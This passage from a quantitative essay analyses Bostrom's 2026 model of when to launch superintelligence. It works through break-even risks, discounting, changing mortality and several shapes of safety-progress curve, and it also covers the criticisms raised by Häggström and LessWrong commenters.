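| 60 years | Ten times as good | 93.3% |

On the same assumptions, launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 97%. But if the planner can also launch later, and the risk falls by 10% a year, launching now is best only if the risk is below 18.6%. If the risk is between 18.6% and 97%, it is better to wait.

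In terms of the break-even probability b, maximising V(t) is the same as maximising e^(−Dt)(s(t) − b), so the rule becomes s′(t)/(s(t) − b) = D. If s is log-concave, s − b is log-concave wherever it is positive, so there is still at most one interior optimum among the dates that are better than never launching. If s(0) is above b, the longest worthwhile delay is at most ln((1 − b)/(s(0) − b))/D. If s(0) is below b, launching now is worse than never launching, and this argument sets no limit on the delay.

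Discounting makes never launching much more attractive, because it reduces the value of a long life far more than that of a short one. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only 32.6 years of life today, and 40 expected years are worth 18.2. If later life is no better than life now, the break-even probability of success rises from 2.9% to 56%. So in Bostrom's results for a 3% rate and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

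If the risk falls towards zero, even slowly, those results no longer include "never", but some of the best dates are very distant. For an initial risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay at a 3% discount rate is 825 years. At a death rate of 2.5%, about nine of the eight billion people alive today would live to see the launch. Launching then is better than never launching, but by far too little to matter, so for planning purposes a date like this is the same as "never".

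### Discounting in both directions

In the simplest model, a higher discount rate always brings the best date forward, because its only effect is to raise D. Once the waiting years have value, a higher rate also makes the benefits of the transition worth less relative to those years, which favours waiting. Which effect is larger depends on how much better life would be after the transition.

The table uses Bostrom's death rates and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each cell gives the risk at which to launch and, in brackets, the best delay.

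| Quality of later life relative to now | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 18.6% (9.4 years) | 16.7% (10.4) | 15.1% (11.3) | 13.5% (12.5) |
| Twice as good | 18.9% (9.2) | 22.1% (7.7) | 24.7% (6.7) | 27.5% (5.7) |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% (9.1) | 26.4% (6.1) | 32.4% (4.1) | 38.8% (2.4) |

If life after the launch is only longer, most of its advantage lies centuries away and discounting removes it, so an impatient person has less reason to gamble the next few decades on a longer life. If that life is also much better, the improvement starts at launch, so an impatient person wants to launch soon.

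The turning point has a simple formula. Let Q be q₁/q₀, the quality of later life relative to now. Substituting W into the formula for r* gives

r* = (h − m₁/Q + ρ(1 − 1/Q))/(k + h + ρ)

Differentiating with respect to ρ shows that r* rises with the discount rate when

Q > 1 + (h − m₁)/k

and falls when Q is smaller. At a 10% yearly fall in risk, the turning point is 1.23, so discounting brings the launch forward if later life is more than 23% better. At 50% a year it is 1.04, and at 1% a year it is 3.4. Bostrom's tables agree. For a later life twice as good, an initial risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay lengthens from 21.9 to 27.1 and then 31.4 years as the discount rate rises from 1.5% to 3% and 5%. With faster progress, the same increases in the rate shorten it.

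Another advantage of a constant discount rate is that the plan stays the same as time passes. Suppose a planner counts only people alive at the moment of decision, and repeats the calculation in ten years for a partly new population. If the death rate and the discount rate haven't changed, r* hasn't either, so the risk still reaches it on the original date and the launch date stays the same.

People often discount the next few minutes much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who hesitates to get into cold water, behaviour that would require a discount rate of around 50% a minute. A decision-maker with such preferences could put off a launch each time its planned date arrived. Bostrom adds that repeated delay could also happen without any individual being inconsistent, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few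 decades.

### When the background hazard changes

With the value of the waiting years included, the condition for a hazard that varies over time is

s′(t)/s(t) = D(t) − q₀/(W s(t))

Future hazards don't appear in this equation, but they can still change the best date. A rise in the hazard affects that date differently from a fall. The two examples below assume k = 10%, no discounting and no value for the waiting years.

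Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the hazard is 2.5% a year. If the hazard stayed constant, the planner would go after 9.2 years, at a risk of 20%. If the hazard will double to 5% in year 5, the planner should go in year 5. The risk will then be 30%, and the proportional gain in success from waiting will be 4.3% a year. That is less than the new hazard but more than the old one, so the planner has no reason to go earlier.

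A foreseeable fall in the hazard can affect the decision today. Suppose the risk of the transition is already 20%. A planner facing a constant 2.5% hazard would go now, with a value of 0.80. If a medical breakthrough will cut the hazard to 0.25% in five years, the best date is instead about 21 years away, when the risk is 2.4%. Waiting until then has a value of 0.83, even with five years at the old death rate. Going now and waiting 21 years are competing dates on a log-concave curve, and a planner who compared only this year's gain with this year's loss would miss the later, better one. If the breakthrough is more than about six and a half years away, going now is best.

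Bostrom gives a larger version of the same case. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might reasonably postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since no more of them would die during the wait than die in about ten years now.

Bostrom's model of shifting mortality changes the death rate at the moment when a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has deployed it. The figures below are for a case in which that moment is now and safety work goes very fast for a few months before slowing down. In this case, life later is twice as good as life now, and the planner is somewhat averse to risk.

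| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Best pause, initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1/40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 1/20 | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

At a 3% discount rate, the best pause lengthens only moderately even when the death rate falls almost to zero. The discount rate already makes up more than half of D, so removing nearly all of the mortality lowers D only from 5.5% to 3.1%.

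Bostrom thinks a sudden change around that time is more likely to be for the worse. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make new biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones or set off a major war, whereas medical advances take years to pass through clinical trials and reach most of the world. He treats the likely rise in danger as a further reason to keep the pause short.

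How much a new risk should hasten the launch depends on which hazard, h, the planner uses. Suppose new technology adds 0.1 points to the yearly chance that humanity is destroyed. For a planner who counts only humanity's survival, this doubles h from 0.1% to 0.2% and cuts the best delay from 39 years to 32. For a planner who counts existing lives, it raises h from 2.5% to 2.6% and brings the launch forward by about four months. A cure for ageing would greatly lengthen the best delay for existing people but would not change the survival planner's date.

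### People now alive or everyone who might live

A *person-affecting* evaluation counts only effects on particular people, which in Bostrom's 2026 paper means people who already exist. An *impersonal* evaluation also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom uses a person-affecting evaluation and leaves the impersonal analysis for possible future work.

In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued the opposite, valuing a one-point reduction in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. In the 2026 model, if the risk is 50%, a one-point reduction raises the probability of success from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. At a death rate of 2.5%, that justifies about ten months of waiting. The earlier figure is more than ten million times as large.

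This contrast is somewhat misleading, because the 2003 figure compares lost time with a net reduction in existential risk, which already accounts for the danger of being destroyed during the delay. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, raising the success probability from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of only 20 years. In this example, the practical gap between the two evaluations is therefore ten months versus 20 years per percentage point. The two papers are consistent because they measure different things.

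The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected strongly to the 2026 paper. He finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future people, since he helped found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom had estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. If only people now alive are counted, the same cut saves about 80 lives on average.

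Häggström calls the paper's statement of scope a "deniability clause" because, if a policymaker acts on the results, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one perspective implies. In Häggström's view, an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Häggström also points out that, under the model, it is sometimes best to launch at once despite a 95% risk of catastrophe. This is true, but among the cases without discounting it happens only when safety work doesn't reduce the risk. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best choice at 95% is to wait 17 years.

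His other objections concern what existing people want. The model measures their well-being, but many of them also care about future generations. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Changing h or ρ can't resolve that objection, because it concerns who may decide and the model only compares outcomes.

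Readers on the forum LessWrong made related criticisms, and Bostrom answered several. Jan Kulveit argued that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end and for a world they understand. He also expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI, despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. He added that superintelligence could help people understand their world. He accepted that people might misuse the paper as Kulveit described.

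Another commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the break-even formula, people with 40 years left, no discounting and a possible prize of 1,400 years should accept any chance of success above 2.9% if they expect the odds never to improve. With a 3% discount rate and a later life no better than their own, they should require a 56% chance. The objection is therefore much stronger against the undiscounted version of the method.

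The same commenter complained that the choice of moral framework determines the answer in advance, and that some of the paper's conclusions leave out the "if" and read as plain advice. Bostrom replied that the title makes clear the paper is restricted to existing people, and that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one possible component of a more complex view, like one party in a parliament, and thinks it is useful to work out the implications of each component separately. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. The commenter answered that governments do plan for the future, for example when they store nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

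Commenters also disagreed about what the public wants. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. That suggests most people give the long-term future some weight, but perhaps not much.

To see how much that weight matters, suppose a planner values humanity's long-term future at w times the total benefit of success to people now alive. The hazard is 0.1% a year for the future and 2.5% a year for existing people. The risk again starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, and the waiting years have no value.

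| Weight on the long-term future, w | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 years | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10.1 years | 18% |
| 1 | 16.5 years | 10% |
| 10 | 32 years | 2% |
| Only the future counts | 39 years | 1% |

A weight of one-tenth on future generations adds less than a year to the delay, so a planner who cares only slightly about them can use Bostrom's person-affecting dates with little error. Equal weights add seven years and halve the risk at launch. A planner who counts every possible future life as much as a present one would set w in the millions or more, so the mortality of people now alive would have almost no influence on the date.

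## Curves with diminishing returns, with and without a floor

Once a planner has chosen a value for D, the yearly loss from waiting, the best date depends on the shape of the curve. The easiest curves to handle have diminishing returns, which means the success probability s(t) is *concave* and its slope never gets steeper. In the examples below, D is 2.5% a year unless stated otherwise, and only Bostrom's model assigns the waiting years any value of their own.

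### At most one peak

On a concave curve, the proportional gain s′(t)/s(t) shrinks as long as preparation helps, because s grows while s′ does not. The gain can therefore fall below D at most once, so there is at most one interior optimum. The same is true of any log-concave curve.

If the gain is at or below D from the start, the best date is immediately. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's work would cut it to 18.5%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 81.5%, a gain of 1.9%, which is less than the 2.5% lost by waiting a year. No wait of a year or more is worthwhile, because each later year would add even less. A wait of a few months might still be worthwhile if most of the year's progress comes at the beginning.

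Concavity also tightens the limit on how long a worthwhile delay can be. At the best date, success is rising by D × s(t) a year. On a concave curve it rose at least that fast in every earlier year, so over t years it has risen by at least t × D × s(t). The total rise is s(t) − s(0). Since s(t) is never more than 1, the best delay satisfies

t* ≤ r(0)/D

For an initial risk of 50%, the limit is 20 years, compared with 28 years for a curve of unknown shape. A risk that falls in a straight line by 2.5 points a year reaches this limit exactly. In year 20, the risk reaches zero just as the gain falls to 2.5%.

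### Fast and slow progress

When the risk falls exponentially towards zero, the best delay is longest if the risk falls at an intermediate speed. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay was 9.2 years at a decay rate k of 10% a year, 7.5 years at 20%, and 3.0 years at 100%.

When the risk falls at 20% a year, the planner waits for it to drop from 50% to 11%, a factor of 4.5. At 100% a year, the planner waits until it reaches 2.4%, a factor of about 20. At the same speed, an exponential fall by a factor of 20 takes only twice as long as a fall by a factor of 4.5. Since the risk falls five times faster in the second case, the planner makes a much safer transition in less than half the time.

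Slow progress shortens the delay for a different reason. At 3% a year, the gain from waiting starts at 3%, barely above the 2.5% cost, and drops below it in a little over three years. In general, a delay is worthwhile only if

k > D × (1 − r(0))/r(0)

The fraction on the right is the odds of success, so the lower the risk already is, the faster it must be falling to justify any delay. At a risk of 80%, a fall of about 0.6% a year is enough. At 20%, the odds of success are 4 to 1 and the risk must be falling by more than 10% a year. At 10%, it must be falling by more than 22.5% a year.

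Setting the derivative of t* with respect to k to zero gives the speed of progress that produces the longest delay. At that speed, the delay is exactly 1/(k + D). For an initial risk of 20%, the longest delay is 3.2 years, at a k of 29% a year. For 50% it is 9.3 years, at 8.3% a year, and for 80% it is 18.9 years, at 2.8% a year. The longest delay therefore occurs at a slower speed when the initial risk is higher.

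The next table gives the best delays without discounting in Bostrom's model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
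| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The published version of this table misprints 31.4 years as 14.3, which hides the peak in the last column. A LessWrong commenter who programmed the model found the error, and the formula in Bostrom's appendix also gives 31.4.

The same commenter objected that the model often accepts a high risk at launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%, which gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. The commenter contrasted this with waiting a few decades for the risk to fall almost to zero. After 40 years the risk would be about 6%, but at a death rate of 2.5% a year, only 37% of the people alive today would be alive to benefit. Average life expectancy for everyone alive today would then be about 510 years. The arithmetic is right, so anyone who finds launching at 32% unacceptable has to reject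 the model's values.

A modest change in values can move the best date a long way, because the peak in life expectancy is often broad. Close to the peak, the gain in safety from waiting another year almost makes up for the loss. With an initial risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the best delay in the model is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The commenter calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

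Slow progress favours an early launch only if launching now is better than never launching. With a 3% discount rate and life after the launch no better than today's, launching now is better only if the risk is below 44%. If the risk starts at 50%, slower progress lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model, from 11 years when the risk falls by 10% a year to 29 years at 1% and 142 years at 0.1%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different quantity, the value of one more month of delay, measured by how much the month lowers the cumulative hazard. In its calibration, this value first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. If research produces no knowledge about safety, an extra month only adds exposure to danger.

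The exponential curve has the same property. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the transition is due in ten years. One more year of preparation would then remove about 0.8 points of risk if k is 2%, 1.8 points if k is 10%, and 0.1 points if k is 50%. The last figure is small because the first ten years of work would already have removed nearly all the risk. The planner therefore can't judge the value of a further delay from the speed of safety progress alone, and also needs to know how much risk will be left at the planned date.

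### A fall to a floor

Suppose the part of the risk above a floor f shrinks at a constant rate k. With r₀ as the risk now, the curve is

r(t) = f + (r₀ − f)e^(−kt)

The success probability then rises at the rate s′(t) = k(r(t) − f). At the best date this equals D(1 − r(t)), and solving for the risk gives

r* = f + D(1 − f)/(k + D)

Putting r* into the curve and solving for the date gives

t* = (1/k) ln[(r₀ − f)(k + D)/(D(1 − f))]

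The planner should wait only if k(r₀ − f), the initial yearly fall in risk in points, is greater than D(1 − r₀), the initial yearly loss from waiting.

The table shows how the floor changes the best date for a starting risk of 50% and a k of 20% a year. Going now has a value of 0.50 in every row.

| Floor | Initial gain in success | Risk at launch | Best delay | Value at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
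| 0% | 20% a year | 11% | 7.5 years | 0.74 |
| 10% | 16% | 20% | 6.9 years | 0.67 |
| 30% | 8% | 38% | 4.7 years | 0.55 |
| 40% | 4% | 47% | 2.0 years | 0.51 |
| 45% | 2% | 50% | None | 0.50 |

A higher floor leaves less risk for preparation to remove, so the planner accepts more danger and goes sooner. When the floor is above about 44%, no delay is worthwhile.

Rewriting the success probability shows why the floor has this effect:

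s(t) = (1 − f)(1 − a₀e^(−kt)), where a₀ = (r₀ − f)/(1 − f)

To succeed, the transition has to escape two dangers, one with a constant probability f and another whose probability is a₀ now and falls exponentially toward zero. The chance of escaping the constant danger, 1 − f, scales the value of every date equally, so it doesn't affect which date is best. Neither does the value of success. A curve with a floor therefore has the same best date as a curve without one that starts at a₀. In the row with a 30% floor, a₀ is 29%.

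How a newly discovered floor affects the best delay depends on whether it is part of the known risk or adds to it. If engineers find that 30 percentage points of a known 50% risk are unavoidable, the best delay falls from 7.5 years to 4.7. If they instead find an independent 30% danger that no preparation can reduce, the total risk rises from 50% to 65%, but the best delay is still 7.5 years.

A planner who sets a fixed safety target can lose a great deal by overlooking a floor. Without a floor, the best target in this example is a risk of 11%. If there is a floor of 10%, the risk takes almost 18 years to reach 11%, and the value is then 0.57, compared with 0.67 after 6.9 years. If the floor is 30%, the risk never reaches the target and the planner waits forever. Comparing each year's gain with D avoids this mistake even if the planner doesn't know where the floor is, because the gain shrinks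 as the risk approaches it.

When only the prize counts, any floor below 100% makes an eventual transition better than none, because any chance of success is worth more than no chance. If the risk is 99% and preparation can lower it only to 98%, a₀ is 50%. At a k of 20%, the best delay is again 7.5 years, even though the chance of success will then be only 1.8%.

### Slower progress with a long tail

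An exponential curve assumes that the remaining avoidable risk falls by the same proportion every year. If each new safety improvement takes more work than the last, that proportion shrinks. A *power-law* curve describes this case:

r(t) = r₀(1 + t/τ)^(−a)

Here τ is the amount of past research, measured in years of work at the current pace, and a determines how strongly further research reduces the risk. Each doubling of total research cuts the risk by the same proportion, which is half when a is 1. In that case, if the field has five years of work behind it, the risk halves 5 years from now, again 15 years from now and again 35 years from now.

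The success probability is still concave, so there is still at most one interior optimum. The proportional fall in risk at date t is a/(τ + t), which replaces k in the rule that the planner should go when the odds of catastrophe reach D/k. The acceptable odds are now D(τ + t)/a, which rise as time passes. The planner therefore accepts more risk the longer the work has gone on, because further work achieves less. When a is 1, the best date has an exact solution:

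τ + t* = (c + √(c² + 4c/D))/2, where c = r₀τ

The next table compares this curve with two exponential ones. All three start at 50% and initially fall by 10 points a year. The exponential curve without a floor has k = 20%, the one with a 10% floor has k = 25%, and the power-law curve has τ = 5 years and a = 1. Each cell gives the best delay, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| D per year | Exponential to zero | Exponential to a 10% floor | Power law |
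|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 years (20%) | 3.9 years (25%) | 3.4 years (30%) |
| 2.5% | 7.5 years (11%) | 6.3 years (18%) | 6.3 years (22%) |
| 0.1% | 23 years (0.5%) | 19 years (10.4%) | 46 years (4.9%) |
| 0.01% | 35 years (0.05%) | 28 years (10.04%) | 154 years (1.6%) |

When D, the yearly loss from waiting, is large, the power law gives the earliest launch, because progress slows almost at once and the planner launches before the long tail can help. When D is small, the power law gives a much longer delay, because even the small yearly gains in the tail exceed D for decades. Cutting D to a tenth adds about 12 years to the delay on the exponential curve that falls to zero, while on the power-law curve it multiplies τ + t* by about three.

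The tail therefore matters far more to a planner who counts only humanity's survival than to one who counts existing lives. At a D of 2.5%, the floor and the power law both give a delay of 6.3 years, so the planner doesn't need to know which is right. At 0.1%, the delay is 19 years with the floor and 46 with the power law. If risk follows the power law, a survival planner who waits for the exponential curve's 0.5% target would wait almost 500 years. The value would then be about 0.6, compared with 0.91 after 46 years.

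Under *logarithmic* returns, each doubling of total research removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk, instead of a fixed proportion of it, until the risk reaches zero or a floor. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each doubling removes 7 points. In a young field with one year of work behind it, the best delay is 4.9 years, and the risk at launch is 32%. In a field with ten years of work behind it, another year removes only about one point. That raises the chance of success by 2% in relative terms, so the planner should go now. With a D of 0.1%, the best delay for the young field is 103 years, which lowers the risk to about 3%.

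Both curves assume that research continues at a steady pace. If total research instead grows by a constant percentage each year, logarithmic returns produce a straight line. For example, if research doubles every seven years and each doubling removes 7 points of risk, the risk falls by one point a year, as in McAleese's estimate. A power law becomes an exponential curve whose k equals the exponent a multiplied by the growth rate of total research.

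A planner who uses an exponential curve may therefore be assuming that the field will keep growing. Suppose a is 0.5 and total research grows by 20% a year, so that the risk falls by 10% a year. From an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.2 years, with a risk of 20% at launch. If yearly research instead stays at its current level, the best delay drops to 5.5 years and the risk at launch rises to 34%. Slower growth in safety research is then a reason to launch sooner, at a higher risk.

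## S-shaped and multi-phase curves

When preparation has diminishing returns, the proportional gain in the chance of success keeps shrinking, so it can fall to the loss from waiting, D, only once. Progress that starts slowly and speeds up later breaks this pattern, so the planner may face two good dates many years apart, with much worse dates between them.

### How a second candidate arises

Suppose the proportional gain s′(t)/s(t) starts below D, rises above it when research speeds up, and drops below it again when the research is nearly finished. The value of making the transition, V(t), then falls, rises and finally falls for good. The gain equals D at both turning points, but only the second is a local maximum of V; the first is a local minimum. The planner still has to compare the second date with making the transition now, because V may still be lower then than it is today. If research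 speeds up and slows down several times, each slowdown can add another candidate date.

Binder acknowledged in a footnote that comparing the gain with the background hazard is only a local test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly warns that, for pauses in a development programme that is dangerous throughout, a comparison at one moment cannot rank start dates that are far apart.

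### A worked example

Suppose the risk falls from 50% to 5% along a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, centred on year 15 with a width of 1.5 years:

r(t) = 0.05 + 0.45/(1 + e^((t − 15)/1.5))

Nine-tenths of the fall happens between about year 10.6 and year 19.4. Let y be the fraction of the fall completed by date t. The success probability is then 0.5 + 0.45y, and its slope is 0.3y(1 − y), which is steepest when half the fall is complete. The rule for the best date becomes

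0.3y(1 − y) = D(0.5 + 0.45y)

This is a quadratic equation in y, so it can have two solutions. When D is 2.5% a year, the solutions are y = 4.5%, which the curve reaches in year 10.4, and y = 91.7%, which it reaches in year 18.6.

| Year | Transition risk | Proportional gain per year | Value at D = 2.5% | Value at D = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
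| 10.4 | 48.0% | 2.5% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 27.5% | 10.3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 18.6 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.35 |

At a D of 2.5%, the planner should wait until year 18.6, which gives a value of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for going now. Year 10.4 also satisfies the first-order condition, but it is the worst date before year 25. A planner who solved this condition numerically and stopped at the first solution, year 10.4, would get a fifth less value than by going now.

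Waiting is worthwhile only if the planner sees it through. Going at any time between now and year 15 is worse than going now, so someone who expects to lose patience or political support after ten years should go at once. Once the wait has begun, the case for continuing grows stronger. A planner who has reached year 10.4 can go with a 52% chance of success, or wait another 8.2 years for a prospect worth 0.74. Continuing is awkward in practice because the risk has fallen by only two points in a decade, which leaves the planner with little visible progress to show for the delay.

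The answer also depends on when the steep part of the curve arrives. Moving the whole curve one year later reduces the value of the later date by 2.5%. If the curve's centre is later than about year 20.5, that value drops below 0.50 and the planner should go now.

### The jump in the best date

A higher cost of waiting lowers the value of the later date but doesn't change the value of going now. In this example the two values are equal when D is about 3.2%.

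| D per year | Later local optimum | Risk at that date | Value at that date | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Year 23.6 | 5.1% | 0.93 | Wait |
| 1% | Year 20.1 | 6.4% | 0.77 | Wait |
| 2.5% | Year 18.6 | 8.7% | 0.57 | Wait |
| 3% | Year 18.3 | 9.5% | 0.52 | Wait |
| 3.5% | Year 18.0 | 10.3% | 0.48 | Go now |
| 4% | Year 17.8 | 11.2% | 0.44 | Go now |

As D rises from 0.1% to 3.2%, the best date moves about five years earlier, to year 18. It then jumps to year zero, and the risk the planner should accept jumps from 10% to 50%. On an exponential curve that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising D from 3% to 3.5% would move the best date only 14 months earlier.

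Two planners who agree on the curve but differ by half a percentage point on D can therefore recommend dates 18 years apart. Neither would lose much by accepting the other's date. At a D of 3%, for example, going now is worth 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the best date. Both would lose far more by compromising on year 9, which is worth only 0.38 when D is near the switching point.

The later local optimum still exists after it has stopped being the best choice. In this example the proportional gain peaks at 10.6% a year, in year 14.5, so a later date satisfies the first- and second-order conditions at any D up to 10.6%. When D is between 3.2% and 10.6%, a planner who found that date and checked that nearby dates were worse would still have the wrong answer.

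### S-shaped curves with a single best date

Many S-shaped curves don't have this problem. Suppose the risk falls to 5% along the same logistic curve, but starts near 100%. The success probability is then 0.95y, and the proportional gain simplifies to (1 − y)/1.5. This gain starts at 67% a year and only falls, since the curve is log-concave. At a D of 2.5%, the gain equals D only once, in year 19.9. Going then has a value of 0.56, compared with almost zero for going now.

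Early progress counts for more here because the chance of success starts so low. Raising an operation's survival rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 doubles it, while the same absolute gain would barely change a survival rate of 50%.

A second candidate seriously competes with the first only when the planner already has a fair chance of success and expects much faster progress later. The next table varies the chance of success today and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the final risk of 5%.

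| Chance of success now | Going now is best if D is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% a year |
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 70% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.9% |

If going now has a 10% chance of success, waiting is better at any ordinary rate of loss from delay. If the chance is 70%, a planner who counts existing lives, and so loses 2.5% a year by waiting, should go now. A planner who counts only humanity's survival, and loses 0.1% a year, should wait about two decades for the steep part of the curve to end.

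### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's multiphase model of superintelligence is the main published model in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again. It separates the time until a system capable of superintelligence exists (Phase 1) from any deliberate pause before that system is deployed (Phase 2), and divides Phase 2 into four parts.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Reason for the pace |
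|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | Researchers have only theory and weaker precursors to work with |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | They can study the actual system for the first time |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | The easiest discoveries are gone, but advanced AI tools help |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | Harder problems offset the benefit of having the system |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | Only fundamental research remains |

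Bostrom calls the rapid fall in risk during Phases 2a and 2b a "safety windfall". If the risk is 50% when the system arrives, it falls to 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years. Another five years at 5% a year bring it to 20%. At Phase 1's rate of 5% a year, the drop from 50% to 26% would take almost 13 years.

If the planner could make the transition at any time, these phases would create the two-candidate problem. Suppose the risk is 50%, D is 5.5%, and risk falls by 5% a year during the slow phase. Going now has a value of 0.50. If the slow phase lasts five years, going at the end of the burst has a value of 0.56, so waiting is better. If it lasts ten years, that value is 0.45, so going now is better. Bostrom's planner doesn't face this comparison because nobody can launch a system that doesn't exist yet. After the system arrives, the yearly fall in risk only slows, so there is a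 single best pause.

The next table gives some of the best pauses Bostrom finds, measured from the system's arrival, when progress in Phases 1 and 2c is 5% a year. The initial risk is today's risk, before any work in Phase 1. The discount rate is 3%, life after success is twice as good as life now, and the planner is somewhat averse to risk.

| System arrives in | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
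|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last from a few months to a year or two. A later arrival usually shortens the pause, because less risk remains by then.

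The same few numbers recur because they are the ends of the assumed phases, at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. Bostrom's full table covers eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, and 32 of its 56 best pauses end exactly at one of those boundaries. Another 12 are immediate launches. Progress slows suddenly at a boundary, so the gain from waiting longer can drop from well above the loss to well below it. The 1.3-year figure comes from the assumption that the burst lasts 1.3 years. If Phase 2b lasted two years instead of one, the best pause for a system that arrives now with a 50% risk would be 2.3 years.

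### Hurrying through the slow phase

Bostrom first treats the arrival date as fixed because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment, while company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose how long to pause. He also expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equally small change in the arrival date. He then lets the planner choose both, and Phase 1 can be shortened by any amount, even to zero.

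His table reports these launch dates relative to the date on which the system would have arrived by default. Counted from today, the best date turns out to be the same whether the default arrival is 5, 10 or 20 years away:

| Yearly fall in risk in Phases 1 and 2c | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 7.2 years | 10.0 years |
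| 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.0 years | 9.5 years |

With an initial risk of 50% and slow progress of 5% a year, the planner skips Phase 1, pauses for 1.3 years and launches at a risk of 26%. If the system arrives after 20 years and the planner can't speed it up, it is best to launch after almost 21 years, at a risk of about 10%.

Skipping Phase 1 can be right even when a year of it would be worthwhile without the burst. Each phase removes a proportion of the remaining risk, so the order of the phases doesn't affect the final risk. A year of Phase 1 at 5% lowers a risk of 50% by 2.5 points. But the burst will cut the risk to 26% anyway, and the extra year then lowers the final risk by only 1.3 points. At Bostrom's rates, delaying the launch by a year is as bad as losing about 2.5 points of success probability, so the extra year isn't worthwhile.

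A planner who can choose both dates freely uses the fastest phases first and adds slow years only while the risk they remove outweighs the harm of delay. At an initial risk of 95%, the burst leaves a risk of 50%. A slow year then removes 2.5 points of risk, while the delay does as much harm as about 1.2 points of added risk, so the planner adds 8.7 slow years to the burst. At most five of these can come from Phase 2c, so at least 3.7 must come from Phase 1, before the system exists.

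Putting the fast phases first also gives the slow-fast-slow curve diminishing returns, which means it has a single best date. A planner who can move the fast phase earlier therefore never has to choose between going now and waiting through a long slow phase.

### The part played by the assumed burst

The speeds in the model are assumptions, which Bostrom supports with arguments about what researchers could do with a real system, not with measurements. Only some of his results would hold if the burst were much weaker.

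A pause for a very dangerous system needs no burst. Using the condition with the value of the waiting years included, a pause is worthwhile at arrival if the risk is falling at a continuous rate above (D(1 − r) − q₀/W)/r. With Bostrom's 3% discount rate and a later life twice as good, and leaving out risk aversion, the minimum yearly fall is:

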